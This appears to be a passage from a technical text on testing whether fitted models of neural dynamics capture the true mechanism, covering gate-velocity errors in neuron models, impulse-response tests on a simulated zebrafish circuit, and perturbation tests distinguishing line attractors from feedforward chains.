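The last two rows are controls, which show that the procedure can identify the right dynamics in other coordinates. The high scores for the value of m are less impressive than they look, because the imposed voltage alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976. That prediction is constant while the voltage is constant, so it contains no dynamics for m.

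This gap is especially large for fast variables. An error of e in the estimated gate contributes −e/τ_g to the velocity error, and any mismatch between the model's velocity and the true equation at the estimated state adds to this or partly cancels it. A gate error of 0.01 produces a velocity error of 0.2 per millisecond if the time constant is 0.05 milliseconds, but only 0.002 per millisecond if it is 5 milliseconds. In the three-variable models, the velocities of the slower gates n and h scored much better, at 0.90 and 0.74.

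Zang and colleagues repeated the comparison without derivatives by starting the model and the true equations from the same estimated gate values and running both for 0.1 milliseconds. The next value of m agreed almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.998), because a gate changes very little in that time. For the change in m, R² was only 0.14 for the three-variable models and 0.34 for the best of the other architectures. A comparison should therefore score the change as well as the state.

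These models can still be useful even though they get the velocity of m wrong. For events much slower than m, treating the gate as an instantaneous function of voltage may be a good reduction. But accurate values of m are not evidence that a model correctly describes how m changes.

### Impulse responses in a simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested models of a simulated circuit that guides a larval zebrafish's swimming in response to visual motion. They recorded all 36 units and supplied the sensory input, so the difficulty was choosing between models that all fitted well. A language model repeatedly rewrote the code of candidate models to reduce their prediction error. It did one search with no information about the circuit and another with a wiring diagram, which showed which connections exist but not their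 strengths or signs, and a description of how the groups of units depend on one another.

Lueckmann and colleagues measured impulse responses by starting each model with a single unit fully active, or with all of them active, and running it for 256 milliseconds without sensory input, both with the fish at rest and with it swimming. In the true circuit, the first group of units loses 1% of its activity per millisecond at rest and 0.2% during swimming, so 8% and 60% remain at the end, respectively.

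The next table compares the best-scoring model from each search. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and the connection error is the norm of the difference between average Jacobians.

| Measure of error | No structural information | With structural information |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction, new stimulus | 0.140 | 0.0003 |
| Connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Impulse response, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
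| Impulse response, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Both models are almost perfect on familiar stimuli, but after an impulse the first model oscillates while the true circuit decays. The first model had learned to predict the middle group of units from their own past, although in the true circuit those units have no memory and respond only to the first group. Predictions from the middle group's past and from the first group match during normal activity but differ after an impulse.

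The second model had an advantage here, because the structural information ruled out connections within the middle group. It recovered the strengths and signs of the connections from the first group, which is better evidence that it found the mechanism. Selecting a model by prediction error also worked badly in the first search. The selected model's error on the new stimulus was about 17 times the median error of the 50 best-scoring models.

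### Comparing the responses to a push

With a trained network, one can use the matched pushes described in the section on inputs. After encoding the network's states, one compares the direction of the two systems' deviations from their undisturbed runs, how fast those deviations shrink or grow, and the state each system finally reaches.

A long time scale alone doesn't show that a network is a line attractor. In a plain chain of 500 patterns whose output is their sum, a push to the first pattern travels down the chain, and the output stays almost constant for most of the next 500τ, as it would in a line attractor. The direction of the deviation distinguishes the two, because it stays the same in a line attractor, while in the chain the cosine between the deviations at 10τ and 20τ is only 0.18. A push to the last pattern would also distinguish them, because in the chain it dies away with time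 constant τ.

Small pushes test only the dynamics near the starting state. To find a false stable state, like those in some of Qian and colleagues' nonlinear models, one has to push the model hard enough to enter it, then check whether the network returns to rest after the same push.

Biologists have begun to use such tests. Qian and colleagues cite work by O'Shea, Duncker and others, who stimulated neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. Fitted models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict the responses, but models with low-rank weights captured the activity's fast return to a few dimensions. Researchers do not yet know how precisely they must target the stimulation to tell a line attractor from a feedforward chain.

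### Which push corresponds to which

The encoder E converts a push δ to the network at state x into a push E(x + δ) − E(x) to the model. The reverse conversion is not unique. If the encoder keeps two of 100 dimensions, each small push to the model corresponds to a 98-dimensional set of pushes to the network, and the network may respond differently to each.

Using the decoder selects one of them, but it keeps the network on the decoded surface, where a model can be exact even if it is wrong everywhere else, as the first section showed. Tests should therefore also include pushes that leave the encoded state unchanged, for which the model predicts no response. In the two-unit circuit with w = 4 and the encoder x₁, a push of 1 to unit 2 doesn't change x₁ at first, but raises it by 1.47 after a time τ. No model in x₁ alone can predict this, so the fault is in the choice of variables, and refitting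 the equation will not help.

An arbitrary push may also take the network to a state it never visits, as fully activating a single unit probably does in the zebrafish circuit. A failure there is evidence against the claimed mechanism but may not affect the task. To test the states that matter for the task, one can search the network's trajectories for pairs of states with nearly the same encoded value but different activity, then run the network from both with the same input. If their encoded values separate by more than the task tolerates, the encoder has discarded information the reduced model needs.
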